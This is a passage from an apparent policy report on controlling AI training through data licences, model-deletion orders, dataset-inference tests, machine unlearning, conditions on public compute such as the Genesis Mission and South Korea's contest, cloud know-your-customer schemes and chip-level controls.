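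B's best defence is to show that the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that EU data protection law then does not apply to running the model, and that A's earlier breach does not make B's use unlawful. Somewhat oddly, a developer that misuses records but prevents its model from memorising them can therefore sell a usable product, though it may still be punished for the training.

The hospital has no claim of its own here. Patients can demand erasure and regulators can investigate, but the hospital can only complain to the regulator, which may then ask whether the hospital should have shared the letters at all. A's breach of contract isn't automatically a breach of data protection law, although selling a model trained on patient records that A received for research would raise obvious questions about its legal basis. The opinion guides national regulators, and courts may disagree with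 it.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition after misleading them about how the feature worked. In a 2021 settlement it agreed to delete any model or algorithm it had developed even partly with those photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

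The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to the case of company B. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system often flagged innocent customers. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same. The order bound only Rite Aid, so a third party that refused would not have breached it.

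The FTC can order a company to destroy a model whether or not the weights contain copies of the data, because the aim is to deprive the company of what it gained by breaking the law. But the FTC chooses when to act, usually on behalf of consumers, and a data holder cannot demand an order. The models in these cases were also small and specialised. Requiring a company to destroy a frontier model because some of its training data was tainted would be a much bigger step.

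Anthropic kept its models after authors sued it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* for copying their books, millions of which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, even assuming that the models retained "compressed" copies of them. But he held that fair use did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated files.

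Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The settlement covers only past conduct, does not license future training, and leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce.

If other US courts follow Alsup, holders of copyright material will have the most leverage over how a developer gets its data. The hospital gave A the letters willingly, so it would have to show that A's copying went beyond what the licence allowed. In American courts, copying outside a limit on the licence, such as "A may copy the letters only for research", can infringe copyright, but breaking a separate promise, such as "A will publish its results", is only a breach of contract. Data holders should therefore draft their most important terms as limits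 on copying.

### Proving that a dataset was used

All of these claims need evidence that the model learned from the letters. The contract can give the hospital a right to audit A's records, but for B the hospital may have only the model to examine. The usual test, membership inference, measures how well the model predicts a document, on the assumption that it predicts text from its training data unusually well. But good models also predict routine text they have never seen, and clinical letters contain a lot of it.

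In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues ran such attacks on models whose training data is public, so they could check the answers. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing older training documents with newer unseen ones, so the attacks were partly detecting when a document was written.

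Testing whether a model was trained on a whole dataset works better than testing for a single document, because weak evidence from many documents adds up. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues compared documents suspected of being in the training data with others from the same source that certainly were not. They correctly identified training sets among the collections they tested, with no false positives. The method needs a comparable set of unseen documents, which the hospital could provide by holding back a random sample of its letters before delivery. Without that sample, it may be unable to make a fair comparison later.

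Planting a marker is an even stronger method. The hospital writes 1,000 random strings, puts one chosen at random into the records it delivers and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it ranks all 1,000 strings by how readily the model predicts them. If A's model never saw the records, the planted string is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The hospital therefore knows its false positive rate, which it could not know from a suspicious score on an ordinary letter.

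The marker can also fail to show up when the model did train on the data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and colleagues hid sentences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The test did not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. With longer sentences repeated far more often, it ranked a hidden sentence above a comparable unseen one about 75% of the time. Removing duplicates from the training data would probably remove many of the hidden sentences as well. The tests also need the probability the model gives to each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but a company offering hosted access may not reveal them.

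### Removing data after training

Even if the hospital wins, B may be unable to remove the letters' influence without replacing the model. The sure method is to retrain without them, which for a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 would take thousands of chips about two months. Researchers have looked for methods that need less computing, known as machine unlearning, which adjust the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

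The results so far are discouraging. In *MUSE* (2024), Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but they often damaged its general performance and worked poorly for large or repeated removals. For all but one method, tests still found strong traces of which data had been removed.

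Some of the forgetting is also superficial. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%, so B could bring back much of the deleted material by accident.

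According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove data from a trained model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests output filters, licences, or retraining for later versions. A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing a lyric, but if the weights are themselves a copy, the filter does not remove that copy.

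### Building a model from removable parts

Developers can avoid much of this by training a separate part of the model on each contributor's data from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built this way at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner would then take a copy and train one new module, called an expert, on its own machines using its own data. The rest of the model stays frozen, so experts trained separately can still work together in one model.

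A component called the router decides which experts process each token. A router normally has to learn from everyone's data at once. In FlexOlmo, each owner instead supplies a short list of numbers describing the kind of text in its dataset, and the router compares each token with these lists to choose the best match. An owner can withdraw by removing its expert and its list, without any retraining.

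The researchers simulated seven private datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and scored an average of 52.4 across 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of merging separately trained models. A smaller version with three private datasets scored 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore sacrificed fairly little performance. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

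The researchers also tested whether an expert could leak its training data. They gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts came close to the original text. A model trained directly on the documents reproduced 1.6% of them, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which was not trained on them, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

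A hospital using this design could keep its letters on its own machines and supply only an expert trained on them. It would need the staff and chips to train the expert, and each expert in the study was trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than a million clinical letters would contain. The guarantee also covers only data that no other part of the model was trained on. If the letters were also in the public training text, removing the expert would not remove them from the model.

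The expert is still a file that others can copy. If A runs the model as a hosted service, the hospital can require A to remove the expert when the licence ends, and customers immediately lose access to it. If A has already sold B a complete copy, B can keep using the expert, and the hospital has only the same legal claims as before. But a court might be readier to order B to delete one module than the whole model.

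## Terms attached to public and subsidised computing

Many governments now offer AI developers free or subsidised computing, often because they want models built in their own country. Some ask for little more than a final report in return, while others want a share in the company. A government that lends a developer its computers can interrupt a training run, which a data holder usually cannot do when the run is on somebody else's machines. The government can also release the computing in stages and check the work before each stage.

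### From application to renewal

An allocation on a public machine works much like a research grant, except that the recipient gets chip hours instead of money. The computing centre, or the agency that funds it, publishes a call stating who may apply and for what purpose. Applicants describe the project, estimate the hours it needs and show that their code runs efficiently on many chips. The centre's engineers check the estimate, and outside experts usually judge the larger requests.

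EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, reviews larger requests for computing time more closely. A start-up can get up to 5,000 GPU hours from one of its AI Factories through a short application (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). Requests above 50,000 GPU hours go through a fuller review. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would use that many hours in about two days.

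A successful applicant signs a user agreement, which contains most of the conditions on results. US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories, for example, generally give free computing time to users who will publish their findings and charge the full cost to those who want to keep them private. The centre then opens accounts for named people and credits the project with hours. Teams file progress reports, the centre may take back unused hours, and a team that wants more time applies again.

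The call for proposals or the access agreement can set conditions on the training itself, such as a duty to keep logs. The computing centre can enforce these conditions by withholding a team's next allocation of computing time. But it does not normally inspect the code or data, so it could easily miss a team using its allocation for an unapproved purpose.

### What the Genesis Mission order requires

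President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. It instructs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines its national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), deals with outside partners mainly in section 5(c). That section requires the energy secretary to develop standard agreements for partnerships, data use and model sharing; set clear policies on the ownership, licensing and commercialisation of what partners create; set strict rules for outsiders' access to data and computers; and establish procedures for vetting users.

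The order itself does not settle who owns a model, whether its developer must publish it or which uses are forbidden. It sets no deadline for the four tasks, although it sets several for other work, and it gives outsiders no right to sue if DOE neglects them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority. Congress had separately given DOE $150 million for AI models, available until September 2026.

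### What DOE has signed and published

In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the organisations but gives no terms for training or reuse. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with later agreements to govern specific projects. The memorandums are therefore weak evidence that DOE controls anything these companies do.

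The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) set out detailed terms for research teams seeking Genesis funding in its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), published on 2 July. These are templates, so signed agreements may differ. Under the milestone version, DOE pays only after it accepts each piece of work. It reviews every project after six months to decide whether to continue, and it can end the agreement if a team misses a milestone. Either side can also end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 days' notice.

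Under the vetting rules, foreign organisations need a waiver to take part, and no team member may come under the control of a "country of concern", a category that includes China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus. DOE keeps checking for risks throughout the project, and if it finds one it can exclude a person, restrict access to data or take back a payment. The team cannot appeal against the outcome of the review.

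On ownership, DOE is more flexible. A model belongs to whichever party developed it, or to both if they developed it together. For a fine-tuned model, the template offers three options:

- The party that did the fine-tuning owns the weights, subject to the original model's licence.
- The laboratory and its partner own the weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the partner owns the task-specific weights.

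In each case the government keeps a permanent licence to use copyrightable work from the project, though it must respect limits on disclosing protected data. The parties also choose whether the outside partner or DOE and its laboratory may deploy the model in the United States. A company could therefore own weights that it had no right to distribute.

The templates' limits on reuse abroad last longer than most of their other restrictions. For two years after the project, an awardee needs DOE's written approval before it gives non-public data, including unpublished weights, to an organisation under foreign control. Transfers to countries of concern are banned indefinitely. A flow-down clause extends these terms to every subcontract that may involve such data. A transfer that breaks the rules is "null and void", but voiding it would not delete copies already held abroad.

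Both restrictions exempt releases under a free public licence. A team could therefore publish its weights for anyone in the world to download, but would need permission to license them privately to a British company. The exemption makes some sense if DOE's aim is to stop foreign competitors from getting exclusive benefits, but it does little to stop a dangerous capability from spreading abroad. The template relies on other clauses for that. The parties must test a model for misuse before releasing it if it could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and they may decide not to publish it. They must also keep training logs detailed enough to reproduce the results.

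One version of the agreement between a laboratory and its partner requires them to publish the model, including its weights, under an open-source licence. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) started a separate programme of open-weight models, beginning with Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with the US company Arcee. According to DOE's programme page, organisations that offer training data propose their own terms of use, and reviewers check rights and handling before accepting any data.

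At least some of the Genesis terms have gone from templates into actual contracts. The *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory, requires the laboratory to pass the programme's data-rights terms on to its subcontractors. By November 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

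DOE has less leverage over the largest AI companies, because they supply computing to the government. In October 2026 eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Oak Ridge National Laboratory leases even the mission's first supercomputer, Lux, under a joint investment with AMD, according to GovCIO Media & Research. DOE can still offer these companies scientific data and expert users, but it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from them.

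### South Korea's rule that models must be home-grown

South Korea tried to control how developers trained their models. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It offered them state-funded chips and data, and planned to drop teams after each round of judging.

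The teams had to develop their models independently, so they could not simply fine-tune a foreign one. The ministry eventually explained that a team could use a published design but had to at least reset the weights and train them itself. Training after a reset starts from random numbers, so none of the finished weights come from another developer's training run.

That explanation came only after a public row in January 2026. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. He had compared the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale signals between layers, using cosine similarity. This measure equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. But normalisation weights tend to be positive and similar in value, so even unrelated models can score near 1. At a public session, Upstage showed its training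 logs and intermediate versions of its model, and its accuser apologised.

Outsiders found that the vision encoder in Naver's model, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can process, was almost identical to the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder, but argued that it was a standard part and that the core of the model was Naver's own work. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver for breaking the independence rule, even though its score was high enough to go through. It also eliminated NC AI, whose score was too low. The ministry then opened an extra place. Neither company competed for it, and the ministry gave it to the start-up Motif Technologies.

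Copied weights are fairly easy to detect if the developer publishes the model, as these teams did. Distillation is harder to detect because comparing weights would not reveal it. The ministry would need the team's data records and training logs, and even those might be inconclusive.

In the next elimination, on 18 August, the ministry dropped Motif for reasons unrelated to foreign components. Yet *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) describes Motif's results on global benchmarks as strong. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif formally objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

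The scoring system explains how the benchmark leader could finish last. Ahn (안, 2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgement and 25 to users. The index was worth only 25 of the benchmark points, so Motif's lead of 16 over LG, converted proportionally, would be worth 4 points. The gap between the best and worst teams was 5 points on the user score and 2.4 on the expert score, enough to offset that lead. The ministry said that Motif had done less well on usability. By October the contest was continuing with the other three teams, so the objection had evidently failed.

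Motif kept its model but lost its place in the next round of subsidised computing. Ahn reports support of around 1,000 GPUs, worth about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team for six months. That price makes sense only if the 1,000 GPUs are also per team. The ministry offered Motif no special help, though it could apply to other programmes. Naver already ran its own data centres, and by September 2026 it was leading a separate state-backed project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

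The ministry has also weakened its own position by changing the contest, since a team has less reason to make expensive changes for the judges if the prize may change before the next round. *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (Yoo [유], 2026) reports repeated revisions to the format and criteria, and in September officials were reconsidering whether to hold the final evaluation at all. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that, as of October, they expected to pick two finalists in February 2027.

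### Ownership, openness and equity elsewhere

Most public schemes let the developer own the model. Users of EuroHPC and the UK's AI Research Resource generally keep their results. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises GPUs that private companies rent out, also leaves the models with their developers.

Requirements to publish vary more. EuroHPC does not require companies with ordinary AI Factory access to release their weights, but in a 2024 competition it gave four European companies 2 million GPU hours each and expected them to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings. The Indian start-up Sarvam, which received the largest early IndiaAI allocation, released the weights of two models in 2026. Open release suits governments that want local companies and universities to build on the models, but they give up control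 over later users.

States in Europe and the UK do not normally receive shares in a developer in return for computing time. India's call for foundation models allowed for both grants and support in return for equity. South Korea plans to go much further with a separate frontier programme starting in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes a state equity investment of 4.7 trillion won, which companies must match with private money. Most of the state's investment, 3.9 trillion won, would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. As a shareholder, the state could keep some influence after the training run, when a state that had only lent chips would have little left to withhold.

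Few schemes restrict how people may later use the model. EuroHPC's calls have generally limited computing time to civilian projects, but that condition applies more to the funded work than to later customers' use of the model. The Genesis template requires lawful use consistent with US national security, and forbids the parties from making medical or safety claims for a model without proper validation. South Korea's contest rules concentrated on how teams built their models and how useful those models were.

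### How much computing governments can offer

The table compares several public allocations with Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Except for EuroHPC's competition, where the hours are fixed, it assumes that every chip works on one training run for six months. All the estimates assume 40% of peak speed at 16-bit precision. For Sarvam's 4,096 H100 chips, the calculation is

4,096 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

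| Allocation or machine | Chips or hours | Approximate training compute | Share of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's 2024 competition, per winner | 2 million GPU hours, A100-class | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.2% |
| South Korea's third round, per team | 1,000 B200 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3% |
| IndiaAI's allocation to Sarvam | 4,096 H100 | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5% |
| All of Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 GH200 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 7% |
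| All of JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine | About 24,000 GH200 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 30% |

These figures are high estimates, because teams spend many of their hours on experiments and failed runs, and no single user is likely to get all of JUPITER for half a year. Training at lower precision could raise them, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. South Korea's planned 10,000 GPUs would make a bigger difference. If each were twice as fast as a B200, six months would provide about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over half of Grok 4's total. But by then the largest runs will probably be several times bigger.

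The United States may be able to offer much more. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans for Solstice, a machine at the U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) Argonne laboratory with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the B200. Using all of them for six months would provide about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the compute used to train Grok 4. But many scientific projects will want time on the machine. The department's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) also lists it as a partnership with Oracle and Nvidia, so DOE will presumably have to agree terms with them before it can impose any on a developer.

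For now, public computing gives governments influence over universities and start-ups, but much less over companies that own data centres or can afford to rent them. Google would lose little by refusing an allocation with unwelcome terms, while a start-up that refused might have to train a smaller model or wait for new investors. The two Korean companies' responses fit this pattern. Naver declined the chance to rejoin the contest, and Motif filed a formal objection to get back in.

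## Commercial clouds and chips: identity checks, records and cutting off access

Commercial compute providers have more leverage over some of the largest developers than public computing centres do, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for providers in AI regulation: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules. Providers don't normally read their customers' code or data, so in each role they have to rely on what they can see from outside.

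### What a provider can see

A provider secures a model mainly by controlling access to the machines. It guards the building, keeps the chips' built-in software up to date, separates customers from one another and watches its network for intruders. It can do all of this without opening the weights file. The customer is responsible for its own passwords, staff and software. According to Heim and colleagues, good practice on both sides protects against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against hackers working for a state.

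Cloud providers already keep most of the records a regulator would want, for billing and fixing faults. The records cover the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. Providers also measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. A customer can give a false name but can hardly falsify chip-hours, because the provider counts them. If someone misused a powerful model, investigators could search the records for customers who had rented enough compute to train it.

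A provider can use the same measurements to verify roughly what a customer is doing. Pre-training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic between them and little to or from the internet. Serving a model to the public creates much more internet traffic. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of over 3,000 computing jobs distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

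That accuracy may not be good enough in practice. A provider that checked 1,000 large jobs would misjudge about 50 of them, and a false report to a regulator could harm a customer. Heim and colleagues also point out that in such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. The provider would do better to ask the customer to explain an odd result. Even a perfect classifier would not show which data a model was learning from, or whether its developer had run a promised safety test.

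Enforcement requires less information. A provider can suspend an account, reduce the number of chips a customer can use or stop a job, and providers already do this to customers who break their terms. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's files to know which model was running.

### Counting chip-hours

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the identity checks that banks use to detect money laundering. Under their scheme, a compute provider would carry out a detailed check on any customer whose compute use was about to cross a threshold. Ordinary customers would stay below the threshold and notice no difference.

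The provider can work out a customer's position from its bills. At 40% of its peak speed at 16-bit precision, an H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the number of chip-hours is

10^26 / (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million.

A customer with 30,000 chips would use that many in about 98 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The table shows where these warnings would fall and how a provider might respond.

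| Share of threshold | Chip-hours | Day, with 30,000 chips | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 million | 49 | Start the identity check, if it has not already happened |
| 80% | 56 million | 78 | Demand any missing documents |
| 100% | 70 million | 98 | Cut off access unless the check is complete |

In most cases the provider would know much earlier. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, the whole run would cost $140 million. A customer negotiates an order of that size with a sales team and reserves the chips in advance, so the provider could finish the check before training starts. The warnings are mainly useful when a customer's needs grow beyond its original order.

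The conversion from hours to FLOP is less certain than the table suggests. An H100's peak speed doubles at 8-bit precision, which some developers now use for much of their training. If such a developer also reached 40% of peak speed, it would finish the whole run at 35 million chip-hours, just as the first warning went off. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure for the same threshold: 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, or about 130 million chip-hours. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that would yield about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would need to set a standard conversion, or two providers could reach different answers about the same customer.

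Bills also include compute used outside the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and refinements can bring a developer's total to two to four times the compute in that run. A customer whose bills add up to 10^26 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25. This overcount does little harm if crossing the threshold leads only to an identity check, but it would be a serious problem if the customer also had to get a licence.

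For the identity check, the customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control. It would also explain what the compute was for and whether it planned to sublet any. The provider would compare the answers with government registers and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report customers that fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. Grounds for reporting could include unclear funding, being on the US list of restricted foreign organisations, or requesting far more compute than current leading models need.

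Banking shows that such duties can exist for years without much effect. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Cloud regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise, but they would know much less than those companies about how the machines work.

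The threshold would need regular revision. In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. The largest training runs have since grown to several times 10^26 FLOP, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year. But a higher threshold could miss capable models, because improved training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

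### Customer checks in current law

The United States came closest to adopting such a scheme in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The rule would also have let the commerce secretary restrict customers from certain countries.

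According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Department's proposal rested on two executive orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy, still described the rule as a proposal. The department does not appear to have finalised it since.

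A narrower duty took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including whether people in those countries indirectly own them. The duty is part of the export rules for chips, while a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring remote access itself under export control law.

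Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example. The rule therefore covers customers much too small to train a frontier model, but only if they or their parent companies have headquarters in one of the listed countries.

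A data centre also has to keep checking its customers after the chips arrive. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies if a data centre starts with permitted customers and later rents compute above the threshold to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already serving such companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

None of this requires an American provider to check an American developer that trains a model in the United States. California's legislature tried to close that gap in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a powerful model, keep records on them and be able to shut down their computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the state's later AI safety law, SB 53, contains no such duties for cloud companies.

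The European Union collects its information from developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the resulting duties fall on the company that provides the model, not the one that rents out the chips. Since 2022, India's computer security agency, CERT-In, has required cloud providers to keep records for at least five years of their customers' verified names, ownership and purpose in hiring the service. The Indian rule has no compute threshold and doesn't require providers to ask specifically about AI training.

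### When a provider cuts off a customer

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported in August that Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate and found evidence supporting parts of the report.

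Microsoft said it had reached its conclusion without looking at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, which showed that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. This is roughly the information Heim and colleagues expect providers to have. But Microsoft had not acted on these records unprompted. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking Microsoft's terms, and the company needed the journalists' account to know what to look for.

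The cut-off ended the unit's use of those services, but Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The archive probably survived. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The case shows that a provider will sometimes act against a government customer, at least under pressure from the press and its own staff.

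A cut-off can be more disruptive if the customer cannot switch to another provider. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, saying Parler had failed to remove violent content. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host.

For a developer in the middle of a training run, the main problem would be finding replacement chips. A saved copy of a partly trained model takes up at most tens of terabytes, so it is much easier to move than Unit 8200's archive. If a provider stopped the 30,000-chip run on day 78, after 80% of the work, the developer could finish on 5,000 chips elsewhere in about four months. If the provider acted on day 49 instead, finishing on those 5,000 chips would take almost ten months. Early checks therefore make a cut-off much more effective, and a provider that waits until the run reaches the threshold will act too late to affect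 it at all.

### Controls built into the chips

Cloud records don't cover chips that a developer has bought and installed in its own building, so some researchers want the chips themselves to carry out checks, wherever they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor or restrict computing hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on published sources, not new hardware tests.

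A location check measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area. A chip can reply late and seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem nearer if its key is secure. The method therefore works best when the owner has to prove that a chip is inside a permitted region.

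Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. H100 chips already have a protected area that could hold the key and sign replies. In December 2025 Nvidia described software that customers can choose to install and that can report where its chips are. An owner who wants to hide a chip will not install it, so a compulsory check would need stronger protection against tampering.

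Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner may be able to alter them through the chip's built-in software. One proposal would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A second proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and route all the chip's data through it. This design is easier to protect physically, but nobody has yet published how much it would slow the chip down.

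A meter on one chip cannot show how large a training run is. In the 30,000-chip example, each chip performs about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP over 98 days. A chip running unrelated small jobs for the same period could show the same total. The regulator would have to combine readings from many chips with information about which ones were working together.

Time-limited operating permissions build on metering. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which returns a signed permission containing the number and a computing allowance. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in its circuits, then subtracts from the allowance as it works. Because each request uses a new number, the owner cannot reuse an old permission. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down, in one design to 1% of normal performance.

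Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, so part of the technology has a commercial precedent. The political obstacle is greater, because a country that bought such chips would have to trust a foreign authority not to switch off its hospitals' or companies' computers in a dispute. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each permission, but Ansari rates such shared control as speculative.

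An attested record lets a developer prove what software it ran without handing over the software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a short fingerprint of the program it loads and uses the key to sign a report containing that fingerprint. A different program would produce a different fingerprint, so a regulator can compare the reported fingerprint with that of an approved program, such as a safety test.

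Cloud customers can already use this technology to confirm that they are running on a genuine, protected chip. Ansari says its main limitation for frontier training is scale, since existing versions did not cover jobs spread across many chips. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin systems would protect a whole rack of 72 chips. This is progress, but a rack is still a tiny part of a large cluster.

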